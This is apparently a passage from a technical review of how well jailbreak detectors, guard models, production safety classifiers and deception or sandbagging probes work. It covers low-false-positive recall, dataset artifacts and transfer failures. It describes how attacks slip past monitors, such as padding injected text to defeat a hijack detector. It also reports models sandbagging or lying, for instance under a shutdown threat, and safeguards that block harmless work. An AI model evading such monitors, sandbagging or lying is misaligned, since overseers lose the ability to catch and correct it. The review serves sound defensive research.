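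| AutoDAN | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| DrAttack | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
| PAIR | 76.8% (0.936) | 82.8% (0.956) | 90.6% (0.977) | 72.6% (0.939) |
| Mean of all twelve | 57.0% (0.935) | 74.2% (0.962) | 60.8% (0.943) | 55.4% (0.912) |

The averages for Llama-2 and Mistral are close, but the weaknesses are almost opposite. An attacker can pick whichever attack family gets through, so a detector that averages 74% offers little protection if it misses one family almost completely. The average also depends on which families the evaluators happened to include.

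Other detectors had these gaps too. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 16 combinations of internal detector and model. In 11 of them, they found at least one family of 50 or more prompts where the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a recall below 20%. When they left out SAA, they found such a family in nine of the 16. Figures for small families are less certain. MTK caught 14 of the 19 prompts in one family on Llama-2, and a 95% interval for that recall runs from about 49% to 91%.

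With a budget of 1%, the highest average recall of any internal detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. On Llama-2, the perplexity baseline had a higher average recall than MTK at this budget, 17.1% against 12.5%, even though its AUROC was 0.574 and MTK's was 0.935. The baseline caught every SAA attack, which accounted for about half of its average recall.

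The study tests known attacks by people who don't adapt to the detector, so recall could be even lower against a determined attacker. It also counts how many attack prompts were detected rather than how much harm was prevented. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The researchers adapted HiddenDetect themselves, as they did GradSafe for every model except Llama-2, so the scores for these adaptations are weaker evidence about the original methods.

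### A detector whose recall depends on its reference prompts

Even with a fixed procedure for setting the threshold, a detector's recall can depend heavily on its reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference prompts several times, keeping the attack prompts the same and recalibrating the threshold after each draw. On Mistral, recall for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across draws.

Replacing 200 of the malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA raised recall for SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average recall for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same number of references with ordinary malicious prompts had much smaller effects, so the content of the new prompts mattered.

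MTK's published code fixes a random seed for each model, which determines the reference prompts and other random choices. The published seed had the highest average AUROC of 50 runs for three models and the second highest for Llama-2, so results from the published configuration are close to the best that MTK can produce. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer why those seeds were chosen, but they recommend reporting results across several sets of reference prompts.

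### Failures that the training data left out

Real traffic may also include kinds of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. Off-the-shelf classifiers are hard to test for this, because their developers may have trained them on almost every known failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own harm classifiers, called guard models, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure.

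With its threshold set on safe conversations resembling the training data, a guard model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B had an average recall of 33.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. Each doubling of the false-positive rate added only about five percentage points of recall.

The researchers then combined the guard model with out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is rather than how harmful. One uses the conversation's perplexity under a model trained on safe conversations. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations are from those of safe training conversations, relative to how much the safe activations normally vary. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a weighted out-of-distribution score.

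| Test set, at 1% false positives | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a familiar kind | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
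| Reported average | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The reported average covers eight sets, one of which contains the familiar kind of harm. On the seven unfamiliar kinds, recall averages 31.3% for the guard model alone and 39.2% with both detectors. Using both improves recall, but neither version is useful against deception about tools or insecure code.

The gains also shrink at lower false-positive rates. Adding one or both detectors gained 4.1 to 12.2 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 1.2 to 2.3 points at 0.5%. These figures come from an appendix that gives 44.8% for the full combination at 1%, slightly below the 45.7% in the main results. The method still looks worthwhile compared with using a larger guard model, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with both detectors averaged 36.7% and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard model alone averaged 36.0%.

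The 1% false-positive rate in these results may not hold on new traffic, because Feng and colleagues chose the threshold to produce that rate on the same 2,160 safe conversations. They tested one kind of unfamiliar but harmless traffic, safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of these, but the guard model and Mahalanobis detector together flagged 98.4%.

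Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut that rate to 7.6% without reducing average recall. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have confirmed that the conversations are harmless. But 7.6% is still far above the 1% budget, and a company would have to repeat the fix for each kind of unusual but harmless traffic it discovers.

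### How many clean cases a low rate requires

Suppose a detector flags 5 of 500 harmless prompts. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. At the top of that range, the detector would raise about seven times as many false alarms as at the bottom.

A result of zero false flags has an uncertainty too. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

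(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a test on n cases produces no false flags, the false-flag rate is probably below 3/n. Zero false flags in 500 cases therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no false flags, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. One false flag raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the 0.1% claim would then need about 4,700 cases.

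A test of the minimum size, 3,000 cases, will also fail many good detectors. A detector with a true false-flag rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of passing with no false flags. With 20,000 cases, the developer can allow up to 12 false flags and still show a rate below 0.1%, and the same detector would pass about 79% of the time.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and come from the traffic where the detector will run. Three thousand messages from 50 users provide much less evidence than 3,000 messages each from a different user. Testing MTK on more Dolly prompts would not have revealed its false-positive rate on ToxicChat.

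### What developers measured on their own traffic

Anthropic's classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, show that very low flag rates are possible in production. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points with an early version, on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is a net increase of about 19 refusals, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant.

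For later versions, Cunningham and colleagues set classifier thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Three of these systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of production queries in their first week, all below the 0.1% target. The calibration data came from real users, which probably helped. The two-stage system also had an advantage because the 0.1% applied only to its second classifier, and a query had to exceed the first stage's threshold as well.

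The 0.05% flag rate for Anthropic's newer system comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on live traffic without affecting users. The trial ran for the month of December 2025 on traffic to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Its result doesn't show how much real misuse the system missed. The evidence on misses comes from people paid to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't measure recall, because many of those attempts would have failed even without a classifier.

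Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to separate from ordinary use because they resemble legitimate security work and even everyday programming. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors instead of fixing a false-positive budget. A percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as a percentage point of false positives on hard negatives.

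The selected probe flagged 0.7% of about 33,000 short, ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. These rates come from stored prompts, including samples of user traffic, not from live use. The validation prompts used to set the threshold for ordinary traffic were unrelated to coding, while the test prompts were all about coding.

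Prompt length was the most dangerous change. Kramár and colleagues built harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions. The selected probe flagged 1.23% of these, or about 10 of 812. Three other probes had flagged between 1% and 2% of the short prompts, but they flagged 14%, 44% and 82% of the long ones. All three scored a prompt by the highest value anywhere in it, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high value. The selected probe averages over short windows before taking the maximum, which limits the effect of a single token.

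More recent reports on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 show how much a flag rate depends on what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which an older model answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Counting those questions as failures lowered the overall score on one suite of tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the science questions.

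In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on its cybersecurity classifiers, accepting that they would block some harmless work. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Anthropic's Opus 5.

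## How detectors learn the way a dataset was built

Resetting a threshold can't fix a detector whose score measures something other than harm or deception. This problem is common because the bad examples in a dataset often come from one source and the harmless ones from another, so a detector can tell them apart by recognising the source. A dataset artifact is a feature that separates the classes only because of how the dataset was built.

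### From construction to a high score

Researchers can seldom collect lies and honest answers that differ only in honesty. They may tell a model to lie in one set of runs and to be honest in another, or have one model write the deceptive texts and another write the honest ones. For harm classifiers, they often combine a list of dangerous requests with a public collection of everyday instructions. Each choice leaves traces unrelated to the harm or the lie, such as a typical opening phrase, a date format or the length of a reply.

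Training rewards a detector for using traces of how the dataset was built. A probe that subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one picks up every average difference between the two groups, whatever caused it. Logistic regression gives weight to anything that reduces its errors, and a phrase found in nearly every deceptive example may reduce them more reliably than a subtle sign of deception.

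Researchers usually test a detector on a randomly held-out part of the data, which doesn't reveal the problem. The held-out examples came from the same prompts, models and templates as the training examples, so the same traces separate the classes there too.

Suppose a cue appears in a share a of bad cases and a share b of harmless ones. A detector that checks only for the cue has a recall of a and a false-positive rate of b. With ties counted as half,

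AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2

If a template sentence appears in 98% of bad cases and 2% of harmless ones, a detector that only checks for that sentence has an AUROC of 0.98. Balancing the classes doesn't change how often the sentence appears in each class, so the AUROC stays the same. A larger held-out set drawn from the same data would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.98. In a new dataset where the sentence is equally common in both classes, the detector's AUROC is 0.5, and it is below 0.5 if the sentence is more common in harmless cases.

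### Harm probes that recognise a style of request

In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

The researchers then trained each probe on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two collections, and tested it on datasets it had not seen. Recall was between 0% and 30.5% on the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% on those in AdvBench. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly but only 0.5% of the harmful ones in HarmBench. A plausible reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions.

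To test whether the probes responded to form or content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the structure of these harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would be a useful further test, because a probe that also classified those as harmless would be responding to the new style.

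When asked directly whether prompts from four of the datasets were harmful, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. Probes trained on these datasets did not use the models' ability to recognise harm.

### When honest and deceptive texts come from different models

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found an artifact in detectors of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). These detectors use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, so they don't need access to the internals of the model that wrote it.

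Recall was 89% (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. A detector that flags texts at random has a recall equal to its false-positive rate, so 2% is about what chance would give at a strict threshold.

The probes were also highly accurate at distinguishing one model's honest texts from another's. Neither set contained deception, so the probes must have been detecting which model wrote each text. That doesn't help a developer check whether a particular model is sandbagging, because all the texts come from that model.

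Lin and colleagues found a similar confound in trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's outputs are. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious. Correctness and suspicion had a correlation of −0.66, so correctness statistically accounts for about 44% of the variation in suspicion. This confound is hard to avoid in sandbagging tests because sandbagging means deliberately giving wrong answers. A fair test has to compare those deliberate errors with honest mistakes.

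*Same Question, Different Lies* describes an alternative, cross-context consistency, which asks a model the same question in several forms. A model that lacks an ability should fail consistently, while one that is holding back (sandbagging) has to choose where to fail each time, and its choices may not match. The method had a recall of 67% at a false-positive rate of 5%. That recall is lower than the earlier 89%, but it is better evidence that sandbagging is detectable. Lin and colleagues still consider the problem open. If 1% of cases were sandbagging, only about 12% of the method's flags would be correct.

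### Two agent benchmarks with different giveaways

Abbasi and colleagues' detectors of hijacked agents produced mostly false alarms at low attack rates. The team also investigated why one simple detector, a logistic regression on word frequencies, looked almost perfect on the synthetic AgentDrift sessions, with an AUROC of 0.999.

Each category of session in AgentDrift has its own generator template. The token "2026" appeared in 74.2% of ordinary harmless training sessions but only 4.6% of hijacked ones. By the formula above, a detector that flagged every session without that token would have an AUROC of about 0.85 on these two groups. Removing all digits barely changed the word-frequency detector's score, because many other words also revealed the template.

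A stricter split within the benchmark didn't expose the artifact either. The researchers trained the detector on four of the five domains and tested it on the fifth, which had entirely different tools. Its AUROC stayed between 0.980 and 0.996.

In AgentDojo, the collection of runs by real models, the giveaway was a set of five fixed attack strings. They appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones, so a rule that searched for them had an AUROC of 0.998. But the strings also appeared in 94.7% of sessions where the attack failed, so the same rule would have an AUROC of only about 0.52 at telling successful attacks from failed ones. The rule is useful for detecting attacks, but it doesn't detect whether the agent obeyed them.

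The next table compares AUROC within and across benchmarks. The step-embedding detector converts each action and its result into a vector before scoring the sequence.

| What the detector uses | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
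| Behaviour and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| All the words | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance on AgentDojo. The last column, which Abbasi and colleagues call a within-target control, shows that most of these methods can learn signals in AgentDojo sessions, so the poor transfer isn't simply because AgentDojo is too hard.

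AlignmentCheck, the prompted monitor that was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its input includes the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tool outputs that contain the injected text, so it can't rely on the attack strings. Its scores may be somewhat inflated because Meta, which developed the prompt, had evaluated it on AgentDojo.

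The experiment can't establish that artifacts caused the whole failure to transfer, because the benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a hijacked session. But one of the learned cues was clearly fragile. The detector that used general behaviour relied most heavily on the average length of tool outputs, which was shorter in hijacked AgentDrift sessions. An attacker can change that length because they write part of the output. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected text, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector with tool counts and from 68.2% to 0% for the one that used the order of calls. They did not check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

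### Does a lie detector detect only lies?

A lie detector needs specificity, meaning it shouldn't flag anything that isn't a lie. One researcher tested this with a linear probe on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The training data contrasted the model's activations on true facts that came after an instruction to be honest with those on true facts that came after an instruction to be dishonest.

The probe separated answers to requests for facts from answers to requests for lies. It also gave low honesty scores to invented answers about things that don't exist, such as the ingredients of an imaginary potion. These results alone would suggest that it generalised well.

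But the probe also flagged short stories, correct computer code and correct answers to simple reasoning problems. It reacted much more strongly to a program that printed an unusual phrase than to one that printed "hello world". Replacing dollars with a made-up currency in a subtraction problem triggered it. It also flagged accurate descriptions of popular misconceptions, and it flagged "No" more than "Yes" as an answer to the same question about liking dogs. The researcher interpreted this as the probe detecting when a model is doing something other than recalling familiar facts.

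Other work supports parts of this result. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier evidence that linear probes confuse lying with negation. *Position* (2026) reports that published deception probes often had high false-positive rates when tested on honest texts with features that resemble deception, such as harmless sarcasm or a recited false statement.

The Mistral researcher tried to fix the false alarms on fiction by adding pairs of stories and lies to the training data, with the stories labelled as honest. Logistic regression then learned to classify fiction as honest while still separating facts from lies. Two simpler methods, including the difference of averages, failed because the many irrelevant differences between fiction and lies dominated the directions these methods found.

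The retrained probe still flagged code and reasoning. The Swahili example in the previous section had the same limitation, since adding harmless data fixed only the false alarms that someone had already identified. The original test used only 20 fiction prompts and 20 factual prompts, and the pattern varied by model. A probe on Phi-3, another small model, mostly did not flag fiction or code, but it also failed to detect invented answers.

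### Giving truths and lies the same prompt

Deception datasets often put the honest and deceptive answers after different system prompts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on honest and deceptive answers that came after the same prompt. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from the same models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

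In the original data, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt. A classifier that reads only the system prompt therefore gets an AUROC of 1. Most of the existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on this data with Llama 3.3 70B, which is worse than this baseline that ignores the answer.

The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. The table shows AUROC for five existing probes and the researchers' new probe. The last column comes from a separate test in which the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it.

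| What differs between the probe's training examples | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or deceptive reply, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True or false reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
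| True or false statement of a simple fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below 0.5 when the prompts matched, so they tended to rank lies as more truthful than truths. Matching the prompts removes one cue but reverses two others. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and disobeys the prompt, so a probe that had learned to treat obedience as honesty would rank the lie as more truthful.

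The instruction test supports this explanation. The fourth probe in the table was trained on true and false replies to identical prompts, and it did well on the same-prompt test. But its AUROC of 0.032 in the last column suggests it still relied heavily on obedience, because the false replies in its training data contradicted information in the system prompt.

The new probe's perfect score in that column is unsurprising because its training data included true statements that broke instructions. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is stronger evidence because it did not train on them. Removing the known confounds may still not be enough. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' confound tests but scored 0.171 with matched prompts.

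Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, even when the model is playing a character. Someone who wants to detect only intent to deceive might not want a probe to flag a model playing a flat-earther.

If most of the lies in a test were instructed, the overall score can also be a poor measure of how well a detector catches spontaneous lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors separated instructed lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72 for deception without an added instruction. These uninstructed cases made up only 9% of the deceptive test responses for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one, so a pooled score would mostly reflect the instructed lies. The uninstructed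 cases may also be harder to classify for other reasons. In one case, the deceptive response disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one.

### Baselines that expose an artifact

A few quick checks can reveal these problems before anyone deploys a detector. Each check tests only some of the possible explanations for a high score.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
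|---|---|---|
| Rank cases by text length | Length alone separates the classes | Every other cue |
| Train a classifier on word counts | Vocabulary alone separates the classes | Word order, layout and context |
| Shuffle the labels and retrain | The score is due to chance or to choosing the best of many probes | Any artifact that matches the real labels |
| Train on a control task | The probe can easily memorise arbitrary labels | Artifacts that are easy to read from the activations |
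| Take both classes from one model | The detector recognises the author | Prompts, topics and correctness |
| Put both classes after one prompt | The detector recognises the instruction | Obedience and likelihood |
| Compare honest texts from two sources | The detector separates sources without any deception | Cues that appear only in the deceptive texts |

In the AgentDojo recordings, the number of steps in a session alone gave an AUROC of 0.675. Wang and colleagues' word-count classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on the harm datasets, and most exceeded 95%. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same words, but it means that their high accuracy on those datasets wasn't evidence that they detected anything beyond word use.

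Researchers can also remove the revealing text and test the detector again. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC for probes of malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found drops of 8 to 38 points in tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. These results need careful interpretation, because deleting "bomb" from a request removes real evidence of harm as well as a possible shortcut. A cleaner test, which *The Illusion of Intent* also uses, compares harmless and malicious prompts that share the same vocabulary.

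A linear probe with 4,000 weights trained on 600 examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. On held-out cases, a probe trained on random labels should average an AUROC of 0.5. But with 50 bad and 50 harmless test cases, the best of 32 independent random probes would reach about 0.62. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, shows how high a score luck can produce. This test won't detect a template that matches the real labels, because shuffling breaks that match too.

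**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe reads a property from a model's activations or learns the task itself. They studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label every time the word appeared. The only way to do well is to memorise the labels word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

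selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% on the control. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it used its extra capacity mostly to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. A simple deception probe could also have high selectivity without detecting deception, because the activations encode the prompt's format and the probe could be reading that instead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations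 encode the target property.

A control that targets the suspected artifact is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they had learned more than position. Deception researchers could similarly shuffle labels within each template or source model.

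### When a superficial cue is good enough

A company that wants to stop attacks may not mind if its detector relies on shallow cues. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a similar argument, calling probes a reasonable tool for jailbreak detection. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, flagging the phrase gives a precision of about 38%, which is good enough for a first screen. The perplexity baseline in the previous section also relied on a shallow cue, but it caught every attack in one family that a more elaborate detector mostly missed.

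Relying on such a cue works only if it is as informative in real traffic as in the test. The five AgentDojo strings would catch an attacker who copied them, but not one who rephrased the instruction. The length of tool outputs is a worse cue, because an attacker can change it without rewriting the attack. A cue must also vary in real traffic, so model identity can separate the classes in a test set that mixes models but is no help to a company monitoring a single model.

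The company therefore has to keep checking the cue against labelled cases from its own traffic. Reviewers can often label jailbreaks by reading the prompt and the reply. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* points out that internal deception is harder to label, because the output text alone may not show whether the model was deceiving anyone. A deception probe could stop working without reviewers being able to tell.

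## How deception probes perform on lies they were not trained on

Because lies in real traffic are hard to label, most evidence on deception probes comes from transfer tests, in which researchers train a probe on one kind of lie and test it on another. Some probes have done very well on these tests, and others have done worse than chance.

### Apollo Research's probe

In 2025, Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open model, using simple facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. It reported AUROC values between 0.96 and 0.999 on the roleplaying, insider-trading and sandbagging replies. This was a transfer test, since stating a fact after an instruction is quite unlike concealing a trade. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) call the generalisation surprisingly good but add that the probe sometimes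 fired on completely honest replies.

Apollo also reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The threshold should have been the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed, but the code pooled the tokens from all those replies and took the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold set on whole replies, recall on the roleplaying set fell to 73.2%. This drop means the corrected threshold is higher, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of harmless replies. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC values.

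### Reversed rankings in small models

In August 2026, another researcher exactly reproduced Apollo's nine published AUROC values from its released scores. In a separate experiment, for each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained one probe on each of Apollo's three datasets and tested it on the other two.

On held-out examples from the same dataset, the probes' AUROC averaged between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, it averaged 0.468. The worst results came from probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging, which scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on the five models. The other 25 results averaged about 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

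An AUROC of 0.157 means the probe's ranking was mostly backwards: in about 84% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer, it gave the honest answer the higher deception score. Multiplying its scores by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.843, but nobody would know to do this without labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause. The roleplaying replies are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers, so a cue that accompanies lies in one set could easily accompany honest replies in the other. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging replies, even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that they learned a shortcut.

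The experiment's main limitation is that it did not include the 70B model, so it doesn't show that Apollo's result was wrong. Its probes were also trained on one of the three datasets instead of on factual statements that followed an instruction. The small models processed replies that the 70B model had written, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may represent another model's lie the same way as an honest statement.

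### The same question on the 70B model

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, ran a similar transfer test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct itself. They used Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. Four open models produced the replies, and each model's detectors ran on text that model had written, which is called on-policy data. Kirch and colleagues had earlier found that probes perform worse when they are trained on text the model did not write. Of the eight behaviours they studied, deception showed the largest fall in AUROC when the kind of data changed.

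Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on each of six datasets, five from Liars' Bench and one of instruction pairs like Apollo's. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfer results were below 0.5. That is better than the results for the small models, though the datasets were different. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper that also covers this model, reports AUROC above 0.95 within each type of truth or lie, but about 0.28 when a probe trained on one type of lie was tested on ordinary true and false statements.

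In the same paper, a probe trained on every type at once did well on all of them. This shows that a shared direction exists, but it doesn't test transfer, because the training data included every type in the test. Al Zami and colleagues left out one dataset at a time. Probes trained on all the others averaged 0.850 on the dataset left out, much better than probes trained on a single dataset.

### A denial that could be true or false

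In the dataset that lowers these averages most, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous science question, and it lies by denying knowledge it has shown elsewhere. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. A rule that flags every denial as a lie therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

The probe supplied with Liars' Bench, which reads layer 20, scored 0.12 here. A probe trained in the same way on layer 40 scored 0.936, but it detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The 0.936 is also only slightly higher than some random directions scored. When Al Zami and colleagues scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions in the activation space, the top 2.5% exceeded 0.926. If one cue almost separates the classes, a random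 direction can align with it by chance.

To remove that cue, they kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They then built a direction for knowledge by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, compared with 0.733 and 0.755 for random directions. It narrowly beat random directions on Qwen but did not beat them on Gemma, which had only 34 lies. An ordinary supervised probe did about as well on Llama, at 0.779.

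These results are not good enough for a monitor that must rarely flag honest answers. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the best of six detectors caught 47% of the lies. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents under pressure, reports a probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%. If the scores for the two classes had followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would have meant a recall of about 71% at the 1% threshold. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed runs by another model, Gemini, so it had no access to Gemini's internal representations.

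### Fine-tuning a whole model instead of a probe

A detector with more capacity than a linear probe might transfer better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which they wrote for an Anthropic fellowship. They fine-tuned language models to read a transcript and answer whether the models themselves had lied in it.

They first collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In each setting, they asked a question neutrally and again under pressure, then checked whether the answers contradicted each other. For example, one system prompt told a model that it would be shut down if its chess rating exceeded a limit. The model chose a worse move than it had without the threat.

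The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest. AUROC on the types in the training data rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model whether it had lied. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and more training did not close the gap.

Detectors worked better on lies that resembled the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models falsely denying that they could work with pictures made of text also recognised deliberate mistakes at chess, since both involve pretending to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help detect lies in roleplay, and detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging.

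A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when asked whether it had lied. This result isn't directly comparable with Gemma's, because Qwen was judging its own lies and Gemma was judging Gemma's. Some of the settings also contained an explicit order to lie, which reveals the answer to any judge that can see it. Still, a company with access to a strong model should try asking it before training a special detector.

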